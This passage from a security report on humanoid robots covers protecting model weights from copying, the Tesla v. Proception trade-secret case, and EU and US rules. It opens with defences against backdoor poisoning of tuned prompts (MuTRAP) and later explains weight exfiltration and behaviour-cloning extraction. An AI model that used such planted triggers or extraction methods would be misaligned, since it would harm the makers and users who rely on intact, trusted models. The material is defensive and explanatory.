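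Controlling how the model is made is more promising than inspecting it afterwards. A maker that trains the soft prompt itself, on data whose origin it knows, denies attackers the access that MuTRAP requires. It could still buy the large general model from a supplier and do the much smaller job of tuning in-house. Al Nahian and colleagues report that each of their language-model experiments needed only a single graphics processor, so computing cost is a poor reason to outsource the tuning. Good training data is harder to obtain, and a maker that buys it must still check it for planted examples.

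## Tesla: keeping AI software from device owners and departing staff

A humanoid robot that runs its AI on board holds the maker's model weights, so a buyer can open the robot and try to copy them. The maker's engineers also have access to the software and could take it when they leave. Tesla, the American carmaker, has faced both problems. Researchers extracted data from the computer that runs its cars' driver assistance, and in 2025 the company sued a former engineer over files about Optimus, its humanoid robot.

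### Seven gigabytes

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 7 gigabytes. Copying it takes 56 seconds over a link running at 1 gigabit a second, or about 47 minutes over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. An intruder who hid the copy in traffic as light as the telemetry Mayoral-Vilches recorded from Unitree's G1 would need about 259 days, so someone who watches how much data leaves a robot has a fair chance of noticing a theft over the network. A rival who owns the robot can instead copy the model over a cable, where nobody else will see the traffic.

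Per-device keys help much less against theft of the model than against takeover. Robots of the same line usually carry the same weights, so a rival needs to break into only one robot to get the model.

A rival that stole a policy trained for one robot's hands would have to retrain it for a robot with different joints, motors or sensors. The stolen policy could still save the rival time by giving it a starting point for the retraining. A planning model that turns "clear the table" into steps is easier to move to another robot.

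### In the cloud or on the robot

A maker can run the model on its own servers instead of shipping it in the robot. The robot sends camera images and the owner's request to the servers and gets back only the model's output, so someone who takes the robot apart finds no weights. The maker can also cut off a stolen robot, or an account that sends a suspicious number of requests.

This makes the robot slower and dependent on a connection. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics model in March 2025, it ran the main part in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot. It reported a delay of about a quarter of a second between a camera image and the resulting movement commands. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels about 12.5 centimetres in that time. Each set of commands covers several movements, which keeps the motion smooth, but the robot reacts late if someone moves the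 object it is reaching for. Three months later the company announced a version that runs entirely on the robot, for places with a slow connection or none.

When Figure announced its Helix system in February 2025, both of the system's AI models ran on the robot. The larger, with 7 billion weights, interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second. The smaller, with 80 million weights, controls the upper body 200 times a second. A maker could move the larger model to the cloud, but the smaller one would have to stay on the robot because fast control cannot wait for a server. At one byte per weight, the smaller model is only 80 megabytes, and the same 1-gigabit link would copy it in under a second.

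Splitting the system this way might not protect its most valuable part. Figure built its larger model on one that anyone can download, so a rival could get much of it legally. The smaller model needed robot data to learn its movement skills, and that model would still be on the robot.

Using the cloud also shifts the risk of theft to the servers holding the weights, which the maker's employees, and anyone who steals an employee's login, may be able to reach. Some of Nvidia's data-centre processors can shield a model's memory from the company that operates the server, which helps a robot maker that rents its servers. This doesn't prevent theft by the maker's own staff, who handle the weights before loading them.

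### What a Jetson computer can lock

Nvidia's Jetson computers combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor that runs AI models, on a board small enough for a robot. Surve and colleagues name the Jetson Orin as a possible target for attackers, but they are concerned with altered software rather than copied models. Jetson has four protections relevant to copying, and each relies on the one before it.

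1. **Fuses.** The chip contains tiny switches that the robot maker can set once and never reset. The maker uses them to store a fingerprint of its public signing key, along with secret keys that ordinary software cannot read.

2. **Signed start-up.** Code built into the chip compares the maker's public key with the fingerprint in the fuses, then uses the key to check the first program it loads. The rest of the chain works much as it does in Boston Dynamics' Spot.

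3. **A protected area of the processor.** Arm's TrustZone technology divides the processor into a normal side, which runs Linux and the robot's programs, and a protected side, which runs a few small programs that handle keys. Linux can ask the protected side to use a key but cannot read the key itself.

4. **Disk encryption.** The protected side can calculate the disk key from a fused secret and the chip's own ID number. This gives each robot a different key, and the disk is unreadable in another machine.

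Nvidia supplies these tools, but the robot maker has to switch them on. Jetson modules arrive with the security fuses unset, and setting them wrongly can permanently ruin a module, so a small company in a hurry has a reason to delay. A buyer or rival therefore can't tell how well a robot is protected just from knowing that it contains a Jetson.

### Why the weights are open while the robot works

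Disk encryption protects the weights while the robot is switched off. To run the model, the robot has to decrypt them and load them into memory. On a Jetson, the ordinary processor and the graphics processor share that memory, and Linux manages it. TrustZone can keep the disk key secret throughout, but an intruder with root access to Linux doesn't need the key, because Linux has already used it to open the files.

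Designers can't easily keep the weights encrypted until the moment of use, because a typical model needs nearly all of them for each piece of output. The Jetson AGX Orin can read about 205 gigabytes a second from memory, so one pass through a 7-gigabyte model takes at least 34 milliseconds. If the processor also had to decrypt the weights on every pass, at 5 gigabytes a second for example, each pass would take 1.4 seconds, which is too slow for most robot work.

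Some processors encrypt memory automatically, at almost full speed. This stops someone from reading the weights with probes on the circuit board, but the processor decrypts the data for any program the operating system allows to read it. Keeping the weights from an intruder with root access would require a protected area that includes the graphics processor and its memory.

A maker can still make copying harder by encrypting the model separately and having its servers release the key each time the robot starts. A stolen robot then cannot load the model once the maker blocks that robot. However, the robot would need a connection whenever it starts, and a rival who bought one openly would receive the key like any other customer. The maker can also put a different mark in each robot's weights to trace a leaked copy to the robot it came from. A 14-bit mark is enough to distinguish 10,000 robots.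 But a rival with two robots could find the marks by comparing their weights, and marking can only help after a theft.

Most of the protection thus depends on keeping intruders from getting root access. Laflamme warned that an intruder with root access to Unitree's G1 EDU could replace its AI models. Anyone who can replace a model file can usually read it too.

### The Autopilot computer

There is older evidence from Tesla's cars that someone who has the hardware can extract its software. In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin told the CCC congress that they had gained root access to the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, by physically attacking its circuit board. This let them extract its code and users' data, including a key unique to that computer. They also argued that the protection Tesla uses against competitors keeps out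 people who need the data to investigate crashes.

Tesla has kept revising the computer, so the attack may not work on newer cars. In early 2024, Tesla also began replacing most of the hand-written code in its Full Self-Driving software with neural networks. The models now contain more of the company's driving knowledge, so extracting them would be worth more to a rival than in 2023.

Optimus probably shares some of this technology. Tesla's lawsuit against the former engineer (2025) mentions a team for the robot's "AP chest computer", and AP is a common abbreviation for Autopilot. It is unknown whether the Berlin attack would work on that computer. Few outsiders have been able to try it, because Tesla has mostly kept the robots to itself. It has put more than 1,000 of its third-generation robots to work in its own facilities, according to The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled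 a trade secret lawsuit* (2026). More outsiders will have access if Tesla starts selling Optimus at the target price of $20,000 to $30,000 set by Elon Musk, its chief executive.

### Copying a model by watching it

A rival may not need the weights at all. It can record what the robot senses and how it responds, then train a new model to respond the same way. If oₜ is what the robot observes at step t, and aₜ is the action it takes, the rival looks for a model π that makes the total error as small as possible:

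minimise Σₜ ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the rival only uses the robot as its maker intended. The maker can withhold the exact numbers sent to the motors, but the rival can still film the movements or attach sensors to the joints. Surve and colleagues also describe studies in which attackers obtained sensitive operating data by passively recording sound and electromagnetic signals.

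A model's ordinary answers can reveal part of the model itself. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI language models through the company's paid interface, for less than $20. The layer was a small part of each model, and the attack relied on details that the interface returned with its answers. A robot that only moves its arms reveals less about its model with each action than that interface did with each answer.

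Copying robot behaviour has a further difficulty, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in 2010. A small mistake puts the copy in a position that the original robot never reached, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next. Suppose the copy makes ten decisions a second, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. In a one-minute task of T = 600 decisions, it would average 0.06 mistakes if it recovered at once. If every mistake instead spoiled the rest of the task, the average would be about:

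εT²/2 = 0.0001 × 600²/2 = 18 bad decisions

That is 300 times as many. A rival that owns the original robot can reduce the problem by putting it in the positions where the copy failed and recording what it does, but this takes more robot time. If a usable copy needed 1,000 hours of recordings, one robot working eight hours a day would take 125 days to produce them. Ten robots would take under two weeks and cost $200,000, at $20,000 each.

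That might be cheaper than developing the skills independently, but lawful alternatives are improving. Proception, the start-up that Tesla sued, records human hands with a glove full of sensors, according to The Next Web. Its founder argues that the number of robots a company has limits its training through teleoperation. A rival that copies by observation faces the same limit, but a company with a good glove could gather data without a competitor's robot.

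### Tesla v. Proception

On 11 June 2025 Tesla sued Zhongjie "Jay" Li and Proception in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Li had worked at Tesla from August 2022 to September 2024, first on the sensors in Optimus's hands and then, from 1 July 2024, on its chest computer. Tesla accused him of taking confidential files about the hands and using them to start a competing company. Proception was formed six days after he left and announced on 3 March 2025 that it had built advanced humanoid hands.

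Tesla describes its internal controls in detail because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The company therefore had to persuade the court that its controls were strong while explaining how an employee got around them.

Tesla's physical controls include badges, guards and cameras, and employees escort every visitor. Each employee has a personal login with a second factor, such as a code sent to another account. Tesla says it limits confidential files to people with a demonstrated need and promptly cancels access when someone leaves. Its mobile device rules forbid staff from using a web browser to open SharePoint, the Microsoft service that holds Tesla's internal files. Engineers maintain systems to detect intruders. Every employee signs a confidentiality agreement that also gives Tesla the rights to inventions made for the company,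 and the security team sends regular reminders.

Li allegedly began copying files on 13 July 2024 by opening SharePoint in an iPhone's browser and downloading two files with sensor diagrams and specifications. Tesla lists 15 days on which he opened files about the hands after leaving that team. The files included a 353-slide presentation on touch sensing, test results, a supplier list, and source code for the hands and their motors. On his last day, 13 September, he allegedly stopped using his Tesla laptop at 2:00 pm but kept opening files on a phone until 8:55 pm.

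| Control | What Li allegedly did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access only for people with a demonstrated need | Opened hand files for ten weeks after changing teams | Removal of old permissions on transfer |
| Rule against opening SharePoint in a browser | Logged in from an iPhone and an Android phone | A server that refuses such logins |
| Password and second factor | Used his own account | Any effect on a genuine employee |
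| Systems to detect intruders | Opened the files on 15 days | An alarm for unusual use of a valid login, as far as the complaint shows |
| Confidentiality agreement and reminders | Opened a reminder email on his last day | Any power to stop a download |

If the allegations are true, Tesla's weakest control was its file permissions. Fortune (2025) calls Optimus a "highly secretive" programme, yet an engineer working on the chest computer could still open the hand team's files. Tesla may have described his duties too narrowly, because a computer in the chest has to work with the hands, and an engineer who changes teams often answers questions about the old job for a while. Either way, Tesla's file permissions did not match the limits it later described in court.

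Tesla was much better at recording access to its files than at restricting it. It could list the files by day, give the minute of the last access, and quote web searches Li had made on his work computer, such as whether an investor funds companies. But it didn't sue until almost nine months after he left, three months after Proception's announcement. Logs can support a lawsuit, but they don't prevent the loss if nobody reads them until a rival product appears.

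The complaint's general account alleges that Li downloaded files that include source code, but its day-by-day list alleges downloads on only three days and says that he "accessed" the source code. Opening a file in a browser can leave a copy on the phone, but it's weaker evidence of theft than saving one. Tesla does not name AI model weights among the files. The "models" it mentions appear to be engineering designs for parts such as actuators, the motors that move the joints.

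### What the court decided

Tesla asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bar Proception from shipping its products or disclosing the information before a trial. It also asked for early access to the defendants' evidence, and Li and Proception opposed the faster timetable for that request. In an order of 26 June in *Tesla, Inc. v. Proception, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen suspended work on the injunction until the court had dealt with the request for evidence.

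The court refused the injunction in November. It accepted that Tesla had adequately identified its alleged secrets and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but found that the company had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025). Tesla could still have proved its case against Li at trial with more evidence.

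Tesla's original complaint offered little evidence that Proception had used the files. It relied on how quickly Proception had developed its hand and on "striking similarities" in how the two companies' hands moved in a video. Both hands have 22 degrees of freedom, but Tesla's head of robotics had published that figure in November 2024. Li had also spent two years working on robotic hands, and an engineer may lawfully use general skills in a new job.

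*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, cites a case in which a company with no experience in an industry allegedly obtained a competitor's secrets and suddenly released a rival product. The court let that claim go forward. Li's experience makes a sudden product easier to explain without theft, and a plaintiff has to show less to keep a claim from being dismissed than to win an injunction.

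The Next Web reports that the parties settled in June 2026 and Tesla dropped the case, but it does not give the terms. No court decided whether Li had taken trade secrets. Proception had raised $11 million and was shipping its first hands to researchers and robotics companies. Li called the lawsuit "a resilience test, or pressure test".

Judges in the same district have granted some requests like Tesla's and refused others. In 2019 the court barred rival companies and former executives of WeRide, a self-driving car company, from using source code and schematics allegedly taken from it, according to Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction to Autonomous Vehicle Company WeRide* (2019). In 2022 a judge refused Tesla a temporary order against a former engineer accused of taking files about its supercomputer and returning a "dummy" laptop. The judge told Tesla that being worried was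 not enough, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Trade Secrets and the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2022).

A case about model weights could be easier or harder to prove, depending on what the thief did with them. If a rival ran an exact copy, an expert with access to both models would find billions of identical numbers, which could hardly be a coincidence. If the rival used the stolen model only to train a new one, the two might share no numbers, and the new model could look much like one the rival had made by lawfully watching the robot.

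### Which route has better evidence

Lawsuits describe staff taking company files in more detail than any public source describes extraction by rivals. The same court's *Tesla, Inc. v. Khatilov* (2021) records Tesla's estimate that a former employee took at least 6,300 files. Musk's AI company xAI claims that a former researcher, Xuechen Li, admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports that Musk's social media company, X, accuses a former lead engineer of copying 6 million lines of source code to USB drives. At 40 bytes a line, that code would be about 240 megabytes, a small fraction of the size of a 7-gigabyte model.

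These are allegations by the companies that say they lost the files. Musk's companies brought five of the six suits against former staff described here (Tesla three, xAI and X one each), and WeRide brought the other. That pattern may reflect his willingness to sue more than where theft is most common. Other makers may settle such disputes quietly. Tesla's agreement with Li sent most claims against him personally to private arbitration, and a maker that relied on arbitration alone might leave no public record.

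The evidence on extraction from devices comes from researchers' demonstrations. The Autopilot researchers showed that someone with the hardware could get the data out without an employee's help. Laflamme and others showed that outsiders could gain root access to a humanoid robot. These demonstrations prove what is possible more strongly than an untested complaint does, but they don't show that any rival has done it, and a company that extracts a competitor's model in its own laboratory leaves no log on the competitor's servers.

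The lawsuits therefore suggest that staff do take company information, while the demonstrations show that extracting software from a device can work. Neither establishes that anyone has stolen a humanoid robot's model weights.

Makers can protect weights from staff more easily than they can protect documents. Many engineers need to read specifications, and a presentation is small enough to copy unnoticed, but few people need a complete copy of the weights. If a company let each employee move no more than 1 gigabyte a day off its servers without approval, copying a 7-gigabyte model would take a week, long enough for someone to notice. Such a limit wouldn't protect the copies that engineers have to load onto test robots. An employee who can open a test robot could copy the weights from it, just as a buyer could from a purchased robot.

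## Laws in Europe and the United States

Until recently, few laws required robot makers to sign their updates, as Boston Dynamics chose to do for Spot, or to repair their cloud services, as Unitree chose to do. European lawmakers are now making such measures a condition of sale. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected products in general, and its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machines that could injure people. A robot covered by both laws must comply with both. American lawmakers have focused on a robot's country of origin.

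| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection of safety functions against tampering |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties, including secure design and updates |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for AI-specific safety requirements for machinery |

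### Duties for connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker to assess the cybersecurity risks of its robot and to sell it "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If this duty had applied in 2025, Unitree probably could not have lawfully sold new G1s in the EU during the two months after its shared key became public. The duty gives less protection against undiscovered flaws, though a careful risk assessment might find some of them.

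The Act also covers cloud services that the maker designs and that the product needs for one of its functions. These probably include Unitree's service for issuing Bluetooth keys and the service that connects 1X's remote operators to NEO. But the Act does not cover the security of a maker's whole company network, so it may not apply to the office computers of 1X's staff, even though an operator's stolen login could give an attacker access to a robot in a customer's home.

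The maker must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Consumer products should install them automatically and let the owner easily switch this off. The Act makes an exception for industrial settings, where an unexpected update could interrupt work, so a home robot and a warehouse robot may follow different rules. Where technically feasible, the maker must also separate security updates from new features. An owner could then accept a security fix without accepting, for example, a new way of collecting data.

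A maker that learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" must notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single reporting platform, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), a copy of the legal text. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty also covers robots sold before the Act's other rules apply.

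A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. The break-in on Unitree's older Go1 would count, since the company blamed hackers, but Laflamme's attack on the G1 EDU would not, because he tested it as a researcher and reported it. Reports made under this duty will therefore provide more information about crime than about design mistakes, and researchers will remain the main source on flaws that nobody has yet abused.

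### Safety functions and tampering

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that dealt mainly with accidents. The new law requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a danger. What counts as foreseeable will change as researchers publish more attacks. After two public Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree's robots, a maker would struggle to argue that another such attack was unforeseeable.

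The maker has to identify the software and data that keep the robot safe and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device must not create a danger, which is relevant to the payloads that customers mount on Spot. The robot also has to record changes to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not, and keep a log of its safety software versions for five years. Investigators should therefore find a trace if an intruder switches off a humanoid robot's collision detection. Someone with root access might delete that trace unless the maker stores it where the main computer can't change it.

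Under the Regulation, nothing may prevent the robot from stopping once someone has ordered it to, and losing a wireless connection must not create a danger. An emergency stop has to work quickly "without creating additional risks", which is difficult for a robot that falls over when it loses power. Makers can choose how to meet these requirements, and the Regulation doesn't require a separate safety controller.

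One rule could affect Boston Dynamics' plan to let customers teach Atlas new tasks. A machine designed to work with some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. A maker could define the task broadly, as "moving parts in a factory", and let customers add to that task within fixed limits on speed, force and area. If the maker defined it narrowly, each new task might need a new assessment.

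The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use, so it may not apply to some versions of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60. It also excludes machines specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. That exclusion probably would not cover Unitree's whole EDU line, because Unitree sells the robots to developers as well as universities, and they stay in use for years.

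### A home robot on its way to market

To sell a humanoid robot like NEO in Germany in 2028, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The company then signs a declaration that the robot meets them, takes responsibility for that declaration, and puts the CE mark on the robot. For many products, no one outside the company examines anything before the sale.

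A company that makes a humanoid robot for the home has to determine whether the EU's Machinery Regulation covers it. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot that uses Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and does chores might qualify as such an appliance, like a robot vacuum. But the Regulation does not define "household appliance", and a machine that walks and carries heavy loads is far from what the term usually suggests. If the exclusion applies, the Regulation's rules on tampering would not cover the robot, but the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules on radio equipment and general product safety still would.

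If the robot does count as machinery, the company can normally assess it itself. The Regulation lists riskier categories in an annex. Humanoid robots are not among them, but systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" are. *Regulation on machinery products*, a European Parliament summary of the law, confirms that categories in this part of the annex require third-party assessment.

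That third party is a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has approved. The maker can choose among three procedures. In the first, the body examines the design, usually with a specimen, and the maker then ensures that production matches it. In the second, the body approves and supervises the maker's quality system. In the third, the body checks each robot individually, which would be impractical for 10,000 of them. If a robot has a learning safety system built in, the requirement covers only that system, and the maker can still assess the legs, battery and other parts itself.

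The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term might cover only models that keep learning after the sale, or also models that learned during development and no longer change. Most AI in use no longer changes after development. If the model that detects people for Digit 5's safety controller is fixed before delivery, it would have to go to a notified body only under the broader reading.

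Updates make this harder to settle. A robot's person detector might never learn by itself, but the maker might replace it every month with a new version trained on data from customers' homes. To the owner, the detector's behaviour evolves. The maker could argue that it assesses each version before release and that the version does not change afterwards.

The rule also depends on what the AI does. NEO's World Model plans and performs chores, which is not a safety function unless the robot relies on the model to prevent injury. The robot's most powerful AI could therefore reach customers without an outside examination, while a much smaller model that detects people needs one. If a learned model enforces NEO's limit on picking up hot or sharp things, that limit might count as a safety function.

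The Cyber Resilience Act requires stricter assessment of products it lists as "important", including smart door locks, baby monitors, alarm systems, connected toys and general-purpose voice assistants for the home. The Act classifies a product by its core functionality, so a router that contains a firewall, for example, is not classified as a firewall for that reason alone. Likewise, a humanoid robot would not be classified as important just because it can watch a baby, open a door and answer questions. A robot sold mainly for chores would probably stay in the ordinary category, which allows self-assessment, but that could change if its maker advertised it chiefly as a home guard.

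| The robot or its part | Must an outside body assess it? |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robot with conventional safety functions | No |
| Safety system that keeps learning after the sale | Yes, for that system |
| Safety system with a model fixed before the sale | Unsettled |
| Cybersecurity of a robot sold for chores | Probably not |
| Cybersecurity of a robot sold mainly as a home guard | Possibly, unless the maker follows recognised standards |

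The first three rows of the table assume that the robot counts as machinery. Under the European system, makers will usually do their own assessments of Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cloud connections, although most of the attacks described earlier came through these. Outside examination is most likely for learned safety functions, which nobody has yet publicly attacked on a humanoid robot.

### AI rules moved into machinery law

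The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add its own requirements for AI that performs safety functions in machines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed this on 27 July 2026. Under the amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers should no longer need separate assessments under both laws, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

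Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". It describes a near miss in which a forklift's AI fails to see a worker and leaves no record of why. The article is partly right that rules are missing. The Machinery Regulation does not yet contain the AI Act's duties on matters such as the quality of training data, but it does require software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The maker has to provide that data only to national authorities, to prove that the machine meets the rules, so a union representative investigating the near miss could not demand it.

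The move also explains less of the delay than the article suggests. The deadline matches the date on which the AI Act's rules for such products take effect, so these duties would not have applied any sooner if machinery had stayed under the Act. The greater uncertainty is what the Commission's new requirements will contain, and EUROGIP likewise says the effect will depend on this.

### Standards that fill in the details

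Technical standards supply details that a law requiring "adequate" protection leaves out, such as how long a key should be and where to store it. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method meets those requirements.

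ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, gained cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 edition. They apply where an attack could affect safety, so the maker has to consider, for example, whether an intruder could change a speed limit. They aren't meant to protect recordings or AI models. One part of the standard covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. Neither applies to NEO, which isn't an industrial robot. A factory humanoid would also need rules for balance, which the draft ISO 25785-1 is meant to supply.

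European standards bodies have been preparing EN 50742, which covers the Machinery Regulation's rules on tampering and was still a draft in 2025. They are also working on 41 standards that the Commission requested to support the Cyber Resilience Act. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI were available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. A maker designing a robot for sale in 2028 may have to choose its processor and key storage before knowing the standards' detailed requirements.

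### Who checks, and what they can do

Notified bodies must follow stricter rules on independence than ordinary paid auditors. Under the Machinery Regulation, they must not design, sell or maintain the machines they assess, or advise on them. Their assessors' pay must not depend on how many products they assess or on the results. But the maker still pays for the assessment, and the public does not normally see the report. A notified body's approval is therefore closer to a good certificate than to independent verification.

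After the sale, each member state's market surveillance authority can examine a robot and order its maker to repair it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers. It can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. It may request the source code of safety software if it needs the code to check compliance, and the Regulation requires officials to protect trade secrets. An authority could therefore inspect the inside of a robot that researchers may not take apart under a rental contract.

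European importers and distributors have duties too, so authorities can pursue a company within their reach even if a maker in China or the United States ignores them. A distributor with reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules must stop selling it. An importer that puts its own brand on a foreign robot takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Member states set the penalties for breaking the Machinery Regulation.

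It is not clear from public records whether any regulator has tested or recalled a humanoid robot, or fined its maker, on security grounds. Regulators cannot impose fines under the new design requirements until those requirements apply. But European authorities already had some powers when researchers published UniPwn, because since 1 August 2025 the EU's radio equipment rules have required internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. The published accounts of Unitree's flaws mention no official test, fine or recall, though an authority may have investigated without announcing it. Spain's INCIBE assigned CVE numbers to several of the flaws, but that does not compel Unitree to fix them.

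### American bills on Chinese robots

In March 2026, the US senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, proposed the American Security Robotics Act. It would bar the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from adversary countries such as China, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). Elise Stefanik, a Republican, planned a matching bill in the House. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* adds that agencies could not use contractors or grants to get around the ban, and that the ban on operating the robots would start a year after the bill became law. Private companies and consumers could still buy them.

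The GUARD Act, which John Moolenaar and two other House members introduced in June, could also affect private buyers. It would put certain humanoid and four-legged robots on the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) Covered List, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). The FCC does not approve new radio equipment on that list. A robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth needs this approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, so a listing would block sales of new models.

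A House subcommittee examined the GUARD Act at a hearing in July (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026). That week, Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026) reported that the full House had passed a separate bill that would ban the military from using Chinese robots. A bill also needs the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature, and none of these measures was reported to have become law by late July.

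Supporters fear that Chinese robots could send data to China or take orders from there. Testing a robot cannot remove this fear, because the maker can later replace the tested software with a signed update that secure boot will accept as genuine. Outsiders also can't inspect the maker's cloud servers, and even an honest company might have to obey a secret government order. This argument does not depend on anyone finding a backdoor in a robot sold so far.

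Moolenaar goes further and says that Chinese robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". The best evidence is the tunnel in Unitree's Go1, but Mayoral-Vilches reported no such tunnel in the newer G1. The case for caution about updates is therefore stronger than the case that backdoors already exist.

The bills also have an economic purpose. Schumer accuses Chinese firms of trying to flood the US market, and Moolenaar complains about their subsidies. At the hearing, the head of a trade association for uncrewed vehicles urged Congress to act quickly, and some American makers would gain from a ban. In *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, industry figure Xiang Ligang calls the security concerns "groundless" and attributes them to American anxiety about competition. Commercial motives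 don't invalidate the argument about updates, which Xiang does not address.

A better objection to banning Chinese robots is that a robot's origin is poor evidence of how well its engineers designed it. Ghost Robotics is based in Philadelphia, yet anyone who joined the internal Wi-Fi of its Vision 60 robot could steer it without a login. A ban would not affect that flaw. UniPwn resulted from ordinary programming mistakes that a maker in any country could have made, and they exposed owners to anyone within Bluetooth range, regardless of what the Chinese government wanted.

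Restrictions by country mostly address the risk that a maker, or a government behind it, might misuse its own access, while design requirements mostly address other attackers. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act allows for both by setting the same technical duties for every maker and letting member states restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons. One non-technical risk it lists is a government's power to demand company data without independent courts or oversight.

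The American Security Robotics Act would still let the military and police study Chinese robots, provided the robots cannot send data to China or receive it from there. This exemption is closer to a technical rule, because a laboratory could check the condition by isolating the robot and watching its network traffic.

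## Certificates and public records of flaws

European law will let most makers of humanoid robots assess the security of their own products. Customers who want an outside opinion can look at the certificates that some makers obtain voluntarily and at public catalogues of flaws.

### What ANYbotics' auditor examined

ANYbotics, a Zurich company, makes four-legged robots that inspect industrial and energy sites. In February 2026 it became the first maker of four-legged robots to be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ANYbotics gains ISO 27001 for industrial robot security* (2026). It passed on its first attempt with no "non-conformities" (failures to meet the standard's requirements).

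ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it must identify the risks to its information, choose measures against them, and check regularly that the measures work. An annex lists 93 possible measures, such as background checks and backups, and the organisation must state in writing which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others.

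The auditor normally reads these documents first, then checks whether staff follow them. For example, the auditor might pick five people who left in the past year and ask for proof that the company cancelled their accounts. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Auditors work from samples, so a result of no non-conformities means they found no failures in the samples they checked.

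This process does not require the auditor to attack a robot. The annex includes security testing of new software, so the auditor may ask to see a test plan and signed results, but a company could produce both without testing the robot's Bluetooth set-up. An auditor who checked whether Unitree's engineers followed company procedures would probably have had no reason to ask whether every G1 used the same key.

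The standard is more relevant to copying than to takeover. Its annex covers changing people's access when their jobs change, which Tesla apparently failed to do for the engineer it sued. An auditor can check this by comparing the staff list with the file permissions. A certified maker may therefore guard its source code and model weights better against its own staff without making its robots any harder for strangers to take over.

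ANYbotics claims more in its publicity than the standard supports. The company's list of benefits, published in Robotics & Automation News, includes "end-to-end protection from robot to cloud". ANYbotics also says certification can reduce customers' need for in-depth risk assessments. A customer could reasonably skip some questions about staff training or backups, but should still examine the robot.

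A certificate states the scope of the audit, but neither article gives the scope of ANYbotics' certificate. Anyone who receives such a certificate from a humanoid robot maker should read the scope first, then ask for the document that explains which measures the company left out.

### A standard for the product itself

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, applies more directly to the robot. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops its products. Engineers must identify threats, set security requirements, test the product against them, handle reports of flaws and deliver updates. For each reported flaw, the company must also look for the cause and for related problems. Unitree does not seem to have done this after UniPwn.

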